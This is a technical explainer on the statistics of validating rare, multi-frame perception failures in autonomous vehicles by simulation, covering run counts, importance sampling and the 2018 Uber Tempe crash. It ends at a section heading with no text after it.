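# Validating rare multi-step perception failures of autonomous systems by simulation

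## Frames, simulated runs and the arithmetic of rare events

An autonomous vehicle or aircraft observes its surroundings through cameras, radar or lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Its software processes the readings, called *frames*, in sequence many times a second. Every perception system sometimes misses objects, and its *per-frame miss rate* is the fraction of frames in which it fails to detect an object that is present. One miss rarely does harm, because the next frame arrives before the vehicle has moved far, and many serious accidents happen only after a long series of errors. Developers cannot wait for such a series on public roads, so they look for it in simulation, where they can repeat the same kind of encounter thousands or millions of times without hurting anyone. The number of repetitions they need depends on how rare the failure is.

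### From a frame to the brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the traditional design as a chain of modules. Perception finds and classifies the objects around the vehicle and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts their movements over the next several seconds, planning computes a safe and comfortable path, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Within perception, the *detector* takes a single frame and returns a list of objects. The *tracker* links those lists over time, so that the planner receives one pedestrian walking at a certain speed rather than a separate box in every frame.

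The tracker can compensate for a missed detection. Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian in frames 1 to 40 and misses her in frame 41. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the tracker moves her estimated position forward along her last known course, widens the uncertainty around it and lowers the track's credibility score. Engineers call this coasting. If frame 42 contains a detection near the predicted position, the track resumes and the miss has no consequence. If the detector keeps missing her for longer than a preset number of frames or seconds, the tracker deletes the track, and the planner computes its next path as if she were not there.

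*Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2026) describes a design that estimates the distance to other cars from their licence plates. When it loses a plate to a brief glare or the sweep of a wiper, it keeps reporting a predicted distance and time to collision for up to 12 frames, which would be 0.4 seconds at 30 frames a second. After that it drops the plate, because a stale estimate could raise a false warning.

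Trackers can also delay a correct detection. To keep phantom objects out of the plan, many confirm an object only after M detections in the last N frames. Under a three-in-five rule, the tracker never confirms an object that the detector finds only in every third frame, because no five successive frames contain more than two detections.

Safety therefore depends on how the misses are distributed in time as well as how many there are. A detector that misses one frame in ten will miss six given consecutive frames with probability 0.1⁶, or one in a million, if the misses are independent. With the same per-frame miss rate, six misses in a row may be nearly as common as one if the misses have a lasting cause, such as low sun or an unusual outline.

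*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a decisive shift towards end-to-end models, which map sensor input directly to a planned path. One motive is that errors accumulate from one module to the next, and according to *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), modular pipelines still lack a practical way to counteract this in real time. End-to-end models do have internal structure, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, but they need not produce an explicit list of objects, which makes it harder to define a miss. The counting rules below avoid this difficulty because they use only the outcome of each run.

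### Runs, failures and closed loops

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a failure as any violation of a stated safety property. One such property is that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. In this sense, a harmful failure happens to the vehicle, such as a collision, and failing to detect a pedestrian is only a possible cause.

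A *simulated run* is one complete simulation of an encounter, from its start to a safe end or a failure. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, write it as an alternating sequence of states and perception outputs, beginning with the starting state. For simplicity, they treat perception as the only source of chance. The probability of a run is then the product of the probabilities of its perception outputs, each conditional on the state just before it. This assumes a form of independence in which distance or occlusion can change the chance of a miss from frame to frame, but an earlier miss has no further influence unless the modeller includes it in the state.

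The *failure probability*, p, is the chance that one run, drawn from ordinary operating conditions, ends in the harmful event. It is a probability per encounter, so a vehicle that has ten such encounters an hour, each with p = 10⁻⁶, has a failure rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour.

Testing is *closed loop* when perception errors change the vehicle's actions, and therefore what it perceives next. If a car brakes late, it is closer to the obstacle in the next frame. The obstacle then looks larger and may be easier to detect, but the car has less room to stop. Replaying a recorded drive cannot reproduce this, because the recorded images follow the original car's path regardless of what the software under test would have done.

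### How many runs

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the other runs. A tester can ensure this independence by drawing fresh starting conditions and fresh random numbers for each run. The frames within a run may depend on one another in any way.

The simplest method, *plain Monte Carlo*, draws runs from ordinary conditions and counts the failures. If each run fails with probability p, the first failure comes after 1/p runs on average. But 1/p runs are too few for validation, because the chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^(1/p), or about 37% for small p. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proves more generally that, with only 1/p samples, a deterministic validation procedure has a fixed chance of failing to distinguish a system with accident probability p from one that never has accidents.

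To have a 95% chance of at least one failure, the tester needs enough runs, n, to bring the chance of none down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small.

The same equation gives the *zero-failure bound*. If the failure probability p is above about 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is less than 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that p is at most 3/n. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, prove a bound for any number of failures, which includes this one as a special case. By their formula, one failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

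"95% confidence" describes the test rather than the system, and means that a system whose failure probability exceeds the limit passes at most one time in twenty. A good system can still easily fail. With 3/p runs and no failures allowed, a system with half the permitted failure probability passes only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it passes 74% of the time. A developer who wants to pass at the first attempt therefore needs a failure probability far below the limit.

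Vincent and colleagues state that the bound assumes independent runs and a simulator that reproduces real-world probabilities exactly. They concede that the second assumption never quite holds. More runs reduce the statistical uncertainty but do not correct errors in the simulator.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that strong prior confidence in a system reduces the number of failure-free trials needed to support the same claim. That confidence can rest on, for example, a simple backup channel that engineers can verify separately. The reduction is only as reliable as the prior evidence, and in this method no amount of testing can support a tighter bound than the prior evidence covers.

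Estimating p takes far more runs than bounding it. The plain Monte Carlo estimate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs, N. Each run contributes a 1 (failure) or a 0, with variance p(1 − p), so the average of N independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/N. The square root of that is the standard error, and dividing by p gives the *relative error*:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np).

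Np is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, and so about 100/p runs. Even then, a 95% interval extends roughly 20% to either side of the estimate. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) gives the example of p = 10⁻⁴, where 10% precision takes a million runs. Innes and Ramamoorthy arrive at ten billion runs for 1% precision at p = 10⁻⁶. Zuev also notes as a strength of the method that the formula does not include the number of uncertain inputs, so a scenario with a thousand random variables needs no more runs than one with three.

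| Failure probability p | Average runs to the first failure (1/p) | Runs for a 95% chance of a failure, or failure-free runs to claim "at most p" (3/p) | Runs for 10% relative error (100/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

### Finding, bounding, estimating

The columns of the table serve different aims, and a budget that is ample for one can be hopeless for another.

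Finding a failure, which Corso and colleagues call falsification, takes only one example. The 1/p figure applies only to a tester who samples blindly from ordinary conditions, which isn't necessary when looking for a bug. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) used a search algorithm that creates new scenarios from the most dangerous ones found so far. In a scenario with a pedestrian crossing the road, a search run entirely in a detailed simulator found an average of 76 failures in 360 tests. These failures are useful to an engineer repairing the software, but they don't imply a 21% probability of failure in ordinary conditions, because the algorithm deliberately sought dangerous scenarios.

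*Bounding* p means showing that it lies below a limit, perhaps one set by a regulator. The number of runs needed depends on the limit and hardly at all on the true value. If the limit is 10⁻⁶ and the true failure probability is 10⁻⁹, three million runs will almost certainly produce no failures, which supports the claim that p is below the limit.

*Estimating* p for that same system to within 10% would take a hundred billion runs, because the number of runs needed for an estimate depends on the true value of p. A developer may still need an estimate, for instance to compare two versions of the software or to add up the risk from many kinds of encounter. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting, which concentrate computation on runs likely to fail, exist largely because plain Monte Carlo needs so many runs to estimate small probabilities.

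### What a run costs

In a recent study by Sorokin and colleagues, a test in the detailed simulator took about 30 seconds with Autoware Mini, a driving system that the University of Tartu runs on an experimental car. It took 320 seconds with FrenetiX, a motion planner from the Technical University of Munich. The whole study ran more than 27,000 simulations and took about 480 hours on one machine with a high-end graphics processor.

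At 30 seconds a run, the 3,000 failure-free runs for p = 10⁻³ take 25 hours on one such machine. The three million runs for 10⁻⁶ take almost three years, or about a day on a thousand machines. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ to within 10% would take the thousand machines five weeks, which a large company could afford. Estimating 10⁻⁹ with the same precision would take them 95 years.

Much of the computation goes into generating and processing sensor data. According to Innes and Ramamoorthy, rendering and image processing increase computation by an order of magnitude, and *FlowSim* (2026) identifies the same two steps as a substantial burden in closed-loop tests of end-to-end systems. Large driving models add further computation. In *Patronus* (2026), simulation ran at about half real-time speed with a ten-billion-parameter model in the loop and everything running on one consumer graphics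 processor.

Simulators without realistic images are much faster. Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pictura* that simulators with no images advance millions of steps a second, and that their own, which draws the world as flat coloured shapes, reaches 500,000 vehicle-steps a second on one processor. At that speed, three billion ten-second runs would take about two weeks, assuming 20 steps per simulated second and counting only the vehicle under test. But we can learn little about what a detector would miss in camera images from what it misses among flat shapes.

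Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a detailed and a simplified simulator. The simplified one reproduced only 11% of the detailed simulator's failures for Autoware Mini and 25% for FrenetiX. In the Autoware Mini tests, the simplified simulator gave the software the true positions of obstacles instead of lidar data. The software therefore could not miss an obstacle, which makes such runs nearly useless for testing perception failures.

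### After a software update

All these numbers apply to only one version of the software. Corso and colleagues assume that the system and its environment stay fixed, and Vincent and colleagues prove their bound only for the driving policy that produced the runs. A retrained detector may recognise objects that the old one missed but miss others that the old one found, so strictly its count of failure-free runs restarts at zero. Developers can carry old results over only with a separate argument that the change cannot have raised p, which is easy to make for a new dashboard display but hard for a new neural network.

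Repeated testing weakens the evidence in another way, and Vincent and colleagues require a statistical correction for it. If a team puts ten versions, all slightly over the limit, through the 95% test, each has nearly a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes and can be released is therefore about 40%. A standard correction divides the 5% by the number of versions, which here raises the requirement for each from 3.0/p to 5.3/p failure-free runs. Rerunning old failures after a repair is still good practice, but those runs are not a random sample of ordinary conditions, so they don't count toward n.

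## An automatic braking system with a 99% accurate detector

In September 2022, Innes and Ramamoorthy of the University of Edinburgh used a short calculation to show why plain Monte Carlo cannot test a good perception system. Suppose an automatic braking system has a detector that is 99% accurate and processes 20 images a second. Suppose also that the car crashes only if the detector misses an obstacle for a full second, or 20 images in a row. The probability of that is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, so a tester would need 10⁴⁰ simulated runs on average to see one crash. A billion computers, each completing a billion runs a second, would take about 300 trillion years to complete that many.

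The answer moves enormously with either input, because the miss rate is the base of a power and the number of frames is the exponent:

| Accuracy per frame | Probability of 10 consecutive misses | Probability of 20 consecutive misses |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| 99% | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 95% | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻²⁶ |
| 90% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |

Lowering the detector's accuracy from 99% to 95% raises the probability of 20 consecutive misses by about 14 orders of magnitude, and halving the required number of consecutive misses to 10 raises the probability of failure by 20 orders. If the true accuracy is 98.5% rather than the measured 99%, 20 consecutive misses become more than 3,000 times as likely. The length of the encounter has a much weaker effect. In 100 frames, a series of 20 misses can begin at 81 different points, which raises the probability only about eighty-fold.

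All these figures depend on the misses being independent, which is a strong assumption for images taken a twentieth of a second apart. Innes and Ramamoorthy used the figure only to motivate their method. In their experiment, the miss rate depended on the situation, and they estimated a crash probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

### A statistical stand-in for the detector

The experiment ran in CARLA, a driving simulator whose rendered streets look noticeably different from photographs. A detector trained on photographs may miss a rendered car for reasons that would never arise on a road. Retraining it on rendered images would remove that problem but produce a different detector from the one in the vehicle.

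Innes and Ramamoorthy avoided images by using a *perception error model*, a statistical model that reproduces a perception system's errors without processing sensor data. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) define it in *PEM* as a function that takes the true list of objects around the vehicle and returns the list that the sensors and perception software would have produced, errors included. They consider the model valid only if the vehicle behaves as it would with the real perception system. They add that properly checking a model built from real data would require physical tests.

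Innes and Ramamoorthy trained YOLOv3, an image-based detector from 2018, on KITTI, a public collection of real street images with labelled vehicles. They then paired each labelled obstacle with the closest box that the detector had predicted, to establish which obstacles it had found. From the KITTI labels they took 14 variables to describe each obstacle: its type, how much of it was hidden, its position in three dimensions and its rotation. (The variables they list add up to 13.) They then trained a small neural network on 37,498 obstacles to predict the probability of detection from these variables.

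In the simulator, this network replaces the detector. At each step, the simulator gives the network the variables for the car ahead, and the network returns a detection probability, say 0.98. A random draw with that probability then determines whether the braking controller receives a detection.

The network was only moderately good at predicting misses. On obstacles held back from training, it gave a detected obstacle a higher probability of detection than a missed one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the labels probably leave out things that affect detection, such as weather, time of day and reflections from the road.

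Errors in the model compound over a long series of misses. If every miss rate in the model is half the true rate, the estimated probability of ten consecutive misses is about 1,000 times too low. Very low miss rates are also hard to check. By the 100/p rule, confirming a miss rate of 0.1% to within 10% takes about 100,000 obstacles, nearly three times as many as the training data contained.

The model also has two limits. It learned only from real obstacles, so it never detects a car that isn't there, and the experiment doesn't measure needless braking. It also samples a new outcome in every frame, regardless of earlier misses.

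Piazzoni and colleagues removed the second limit in their own model. They divided the area around the vehicle into zones, distinguished four levels of visibility, and fitted a Markov chain for each combination. In each chain, the chance of detecting an object depends on whether the system detected it in the previous step, so misses can persist. Their labels came only twice a second, so the chains describe persistence over half-seconds rather than individual camera frames. Their model does not produce false detections either.

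They used it to compare sensors in simulation, with Baidu's open-source Apollo software driving the car. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, the car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of 500 runs with only a camera, and in none with lidar. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar model, but large errors in the pedestrian's estimated position kept the software from recognising the coming collision. Comparing miss rates would not have revealed this problem.

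### The braking scenario and its safety margin

Innes and Ramamoorthy's test car follows another car along a straight road. Both start at 70 km/h, 15 metres apart, and at the end of the road the front car brakes abruptly. Each run lasts 100 steps of 0.05 seconds. The controller applies the emergency brakes if perception reports an obstacle within 10 metres, and otherwise drives towards its maximum speed. It has no tracker to carry detections over from earlier frames, so it treats a frame in which the detector misses the car ahead as a clear road.

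A run counts as a crash if the distance between the cars ever falls below two metres. That distance runs from the camera behind the windscreen to the rear of the car ahead, so the real gap is smaller. Innes and Ramamoorthy wrote the rule in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time:

□₍₀,T₎ (distance ≥ 2 m), or "at every moment from 0 to T, the distance is at least two metres".

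This language turns a rule into a numerical margin, called robustness. In its classical form, the margin here is the smallest distance in the run minus two metres. A car that gets no closer than 3.5 metres has a margin of +1.5, and one that gets as close as 1.2 metres has a margin of −0.8. The margin ranks safe runs by how close they came to a crash, which a count of crashes cannot do.

Other definitions of the margin rank the runs differently. If the margin is based on averages, a run in which the car stays fairly close for a long time can rank as more dangerous than one in which it briefly gets slightly closer. Innes and Ramamoorthy tried three definitions. These led to different behaviour partway through the procedure, but the final estimates all lay between 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

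### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws runs from a distribution in which failures are common, called the *proposal distribution*, and weights each run to correct for the change in distribution. In the braking test, the proposal amounts to a worse detector. A run's weight is its probability with the original detector divided by its probability with the worse one. To estimate the failure probability, the tester adds up the weights of the runs that crash and divides by the total number of runs.

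Suppose an encounter lasts three frames and the car crashes only if the detector misses all three. With a 1% miss rate, the crash probability is p = 10⁻⁶. If the tester substitutes a detector that misses half the time, one run in eight will end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 × 10⁻⁶, and one eighth of that is 10⁻⁶, the correct probability. With 800 runs, the tester can expect about 100 crashes and a relative error of about 9%. Plain Monte Carlo would need roughly 100 million runs to reach the same error.

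The best possible proposal produces only failures, each as often as it occurs among real failures. Renganathan and Booth (2026) prove in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* that a single run from this proposal would give the exact answer, because every run would have the same weight, p. Constructing this proposal requires already knowing p, so practical methods try to approximate the ideal one. Renganathan and Booth also point out that a bad approximation can have higher variance than plain Monte Carlo.

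### Lowering the threshold in stages

A good proposal for the braking test has to cause misses when they matter and otherwise behave like the original detector. Many earlier methods chose a proposal for whole runs or for their starting conditions. Innes and Ramamoorthy made the miss rate depend on the current state instead, using a small neural network that takes the distance to the car ahead and returns a detection probability. The weight of a run then has one factor per frame:

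w = ∏ₜ p(aₜ | sₜ) / q(aₜ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the outcome in frame t (a detection or a miss), sₜ is the state at that moment, p comes from the perception error model and q from the proposal.

Ideally, the tester would fit the proposal to a set of crashes, but at the start there are none. The *cross-entropy method* gets around this by temporarily counting near misses as failures:

1. Run a batch of simulations with the current proposal, which at first imitates the perception error model.
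2. Rank the runs by safety margin and set a temporary threshold that only the most dangerous few per cent reach.
3. Adjust the proposal to make those runs more likely, giving more influence to runs with larger weights.
4. Repeat with the new proposal, tightening the threshold until it reaches the real definition of a crash.

Suppose the five most dangerous runs in the first batch came within seven metres. Seven metres then becomes the temporary threshold for failure. The adjusted proposal produces such runs more often, and a few of them may come within five metres, which becomes the next threshold. Innes and Ramamoorthy used ten stages of 100 runs each. They then ran 100 final simulations with the finished proposal and based the estimate on those alone.

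Each weight used in step 3 is a product of up to 100 factors, so the largest in a batch can exceed the smallest by many orders of magnitude. The runs with small weights then have almost no influence on the proposal, and if they contain the only route to a lower threshold, the procedure stalls. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) describes a common remedy, which is to cap every weight at some maximum. Limiting the ratio for each frame isn't enough, because even a limit of 10 per frame allows a weight of 10¹⁰⁰ over 100 frames.

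Innes and Ramamoorthy raised each weight to the power 0.1, which reduces a ratio of 10²⁰ to 100. They did this only while adjusting the proposal and used the full weights for the final estimate, so the smoothing does not distort the estimate directly. It can still affect which proposal the procedure reaches, because it gives very improbable runs far more influence than their real probability justifies.

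### Why many crashes can give a bad estimate

Innes and Ramamoorthy compared their adaptive method with plain Monte Carlo and with a crude form of importance sampling, in which the detector misses 50% of the time whatever the situation. They repeated each test ten times and reported averages:

| Method | Crashes / runs | Estimated crash probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 0 / 10,000 | 0 | – |
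| Flat 50% detector | 77 / 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |
| Flat 50% detector | 748 / 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive method | 52 / 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Plain Monte Carlo produced no crashes in 10,000 runs, which by the 3/n rule shows only that p is at most about 3 × 10⁻⁴. If the adaptive estimate is right, the first crash would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ plain runs on average.

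The flat detector caused the most crashes, but its two estimates are clearly wrong. The estimate rose by a factor of about 18,000 with ten times as many runs. This happened because the flat detector misses the car in about 50 of the 100 frames, including many where a miss makes no difference, and such a run would be extremely unlikely with the original detector. Based on the likelihoods that Innes and Ramamoorthy report, a typical crash with the flat detector has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷ under the perception error model, compared with about 10⁻¹⁸ for a typical crash from the adaptive method.

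The weights show the same problem. The flat detector produces any particular sequence of 100 detections and misses with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, so a typical crash has a weight of about 10⁻⁵⁷. The estimate from 100 runs is roughly a billion times larger, so nearly all of it must come from a few crashes that happened to contain fewer unnecessary misses.

Importance sampling with the flat detector hardly ever produces the realistic crashes, which account for most of the true probability. A typical one has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ in plain Monte Carlo, which runs the original system, but only 10⁻³⁰ with the flat detector, so it is about a trillion times less likely to appear.

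Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, turn this observation into a rule that the number of runs needed is roughly exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the proposal is from the distribution of real failures. For the flat detector, the likelihoods above imply about 10²⁶ runs. With fewer runs, the estimate will probably be too low. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, explain that this happens because the runs with the heaviest weights have not yet turned up. Importance sampling is still correct on average, but only because an extremely rare run with a huge weight would make up for all the low estimates.

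The standard error doesn't reveal this problem, because it is calculated from the same incomplete set of weights. With 100 runs, the standard error was 18% of the estimate for the flat detector and 76% for the adaptive method. Choosing the estimate with the smaller relative standard error would have meant choosing the flat detector's, which was wrong by more than 30 orders of magnitude. Chatterjee and Diaconis call this kind of test "fundamentally flawed", and prove that for any chosen tolerance there is a number of runs by which an estimate will very probably have passed the test, however hard the problem is.

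They suggest measuring the heaviest run's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated samples. If the share is below, say, 1%, the sample is probably large enough, although they also construct a case in which this test fails. A sample of 100 runs can never meet the 1% threshold, because the heaviest of 100 weights always makes up at least 1% of the total.

The adaptive estimate is much more credible than the flat detector's, but its standard error is 76%, so even the order of magnitude is uncertain. If 100 final runs were too few, the true value is probably higher. Innes and Ramamoorthy could not check the estimate against an independent value because plain Monte Carlo was infeasible, so they relied on the share of runs that crashed and the likelihood of those crashes. The flat detector shows that the share alone is worthless as evidence. High likelihoods are better evidence, but they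 do not show that the proposal covers every important way to crash.

### From 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻¹⁵

The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is more than 25 orders of magnitude above the opening figure of 10⁻⁴⁰, but the two describe different situations. In the opening example, a crash takes exactly 20 consecutive misses at a constant miss rate of 1%. In the simulation, the number of misses needed depends on the speeds and distances, and the miss rate depends on the state.

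The difference can be roughly reconstructed from the reported likelihoods. The flat detector's crashes contain about 50 misses each and have a typical probability of 10⁻⁸⁷, which implies a miss rate of around 2% in this scenario. That fits the 98% to 99.9% detection rates that Innes and Ramamoorthy give for distances at which the car is not in danger. At a 2% miss rate, a run with ten misses and 90 detections has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸, the same as a typical crash from the adaptive method. So a crash seems to have required about ten misses, not 20.

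Halving the number of misses accounts for most of the gap, since ten misses at 1% have a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Doubling the miss rate to 2% multiplies that probability by about 1,000. The remaining factor of about 500 comes from the many sets of frames in which ten misses lead to a crash. The misses need not be consecutive, because a car that brakes only in some frames may stop too late.

The proposal produced by the ten stages is consistent with this. At safe distances it detected the car ahead about as often as the original model did, but it gradually detected it less as the cars approached the point where a crash was unavoidable without braking. Its misses were therefore concentrated where they were most likely to cause a crash, which is why its crashes were so much more probable than those of the flat detector.

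Miss rates can also differ between encounters, which a single average hides. If half of all cars have a miss rate of 0.1% and the other half 1.9%, the average is still 1%, but the probability of 20 consecutive misses is almost 200,000 times the 10⁻⁴⁰ for a uniform 1% miss rate. Practically all of that probability comes from the cars that are harder to detect. The braking experiment repeated one scenario, so it did not include this variation.

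### Later tests of the method

Innes and Ramamoorthy's next paper, *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024), gives reason to doubt the adaptive method. They simulated a highway lane change with a lidar detector, used the method to estimate how often the car would break each of four traffic rules, and compared the estimates with reference values from 100,000 plain runs. For a rule against driving too slowly and holding up traffic, the reference value was 3.6 × 10⁻³, while the adaptive method gave 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Its estimate for the rule on safe distances was too low by a factor of more than 1,000, and the method found no failures for the rarest violation.

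In the slow-driving case, the number of violations rose from stage to stage while the estimated probability fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy concluded that the proposal had drifted towards a small set of unlikely failures. Smoothing the weights may have contributed, though they did not test this. They turned to multilevel splitting, which copies the runs that come closest to failure and needs no learned proposal.

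This shows that the method can produce plenty of failures and still give an estimate that is wrong by 15 orders of magnitude. The braking experiment had no check that would have detected such an error. This doesn't prove that the braking estimate is wrong by a similar amount, since the braking problem was simpler, with one other car, no errors in measured position, and a proposal that depended only on distance.

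Other researchers have had better results with proposals that depend on the state. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, tested a new method on four simulated systems, including a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk and a fighter jet avoiding the ground. On average, its estimates were within 6% of reference values from ten million plain runs. A version of the cross-entropy method that used the same proposal in every state was off by 18% to 63%. In one test, a pendulum could fall left or right, but the cross-entropy proposal produced falls in only one direction, so its estimate was about half the reference value.

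*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) had already shown mathematically that a proposal distribution that misses one way of failing can severely underestimate the failure probability even when the measured error is small. Delecki and colleagues could detect this problem because their failure probabilities, between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁵, were high enough to estimate with plain Monte Carlo for comparison. Their success does not establish that the method would work at 10⁻¹⁵.

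More recent work has extended the range of such checks. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, applied importance sampling to long sequences of actions by AI agents. They tested it on more than 300 rare events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees for a finite number of runs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies learned sampling methods, previously used on simple academic planners, to a commercial truck's software.

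*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) uses perception error models, which cover missed detections and measurement noise, to design the controller as well as to test it. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) accounts for uncertainty about the miss rates by dividing the possible states into bins and giving each bin a confidence interval for the detection probability instead of a single value. The safety calculation can then use the least favourable values in those intervals, so a bin with little data leads to a more cautious result.

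## The 2018 Tempe crash and errors that persist across frames

Real perception errors can persist from one frame to the next, unlike the misses in the braking simulation. On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its software had wrongly predicted her path for more than four seconds.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed those seconds from the vehicle's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the modified Volvo XC90 was driving itself in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph. It was 9:58 p.m., and street lights lit the road. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, where there was no crosswalk.

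### From first detection to impact

The system combined radar, lidar and cameras, and classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted each object's path from its previous positions and a goal based on its classification. For example, the system assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", so it treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the system ignored all its earlier positions when predicting its path.

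| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
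| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, on a collision course |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system first recognised an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. After that second, the system still could not avoid a collision within those braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph. It had been slowing mainly because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

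The system could have stopped in time if it had predicted her path correctly a little earlier. Within its own limits, it needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph. Based on the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the collision, but only 28 metres away at 1.5 seconds.

### One lasting cause

The sensors had detected something at the woman's position, but the system's predictions about where she was going stayed wrong for 4.4 seconds. A test that counted only detections would have scored most of these frames as successes.

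The log entries appear to be a tenth of a second apart, which makes about 44 wrong predictions in a row. If each prediction had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the probability of 44 consecutive errors would be 10⁻⁸⁸. Even with a 50% chance, it would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. Uber's fleet had driven this route only about 50,000 times, so independent errors are not a plausible explanation.

The software's design turned nearly all of the classifications into the same mistake, even though they seemed to change at random. The software had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stand still, and each change of classification erased the movement history that could have corrected these assumptions. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the predicted path continued along the lane even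 though the classification stayed at "bicycle", so the lost history was not the only problem.

Uber had introduced the one-second delay because false alarms could have made the vehicle brake violently for no reason. Waiting is a sensible way to filter out errors that disappear after a few frames. In Tempe, however, the hazard was real, and the delay used up most of the time left before the collision.

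The 50,000 earlier trips could not have ruled out such a crash. Even if none had ended in a serious collision and the software had never changed, the 3/n rule would support only an upper limit of 6 × 10⁻⁵ serious collisions per trip. A human operator could also intervene, so those trips did not test the software alone. People crossing away from crosswalks were a known hazard. Operators told investigators that they encountered them, and Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

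After the crash, Uber removed the braking delay, kept an object's history when its classification changed, and added crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians. It then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes this as a simulation of the recorded sensor data. Recorded data does not change when the simulated car brakes, so a replay is better evidence of earlier recognition than of a safe stop.

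Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking system during automated driving, partly to avoid radar interference. When Volvo simulated the crash with the system on, the system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so the simulation left out the perception errors. A physical test by Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom is better evidence. In that test, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

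### The operator and the company

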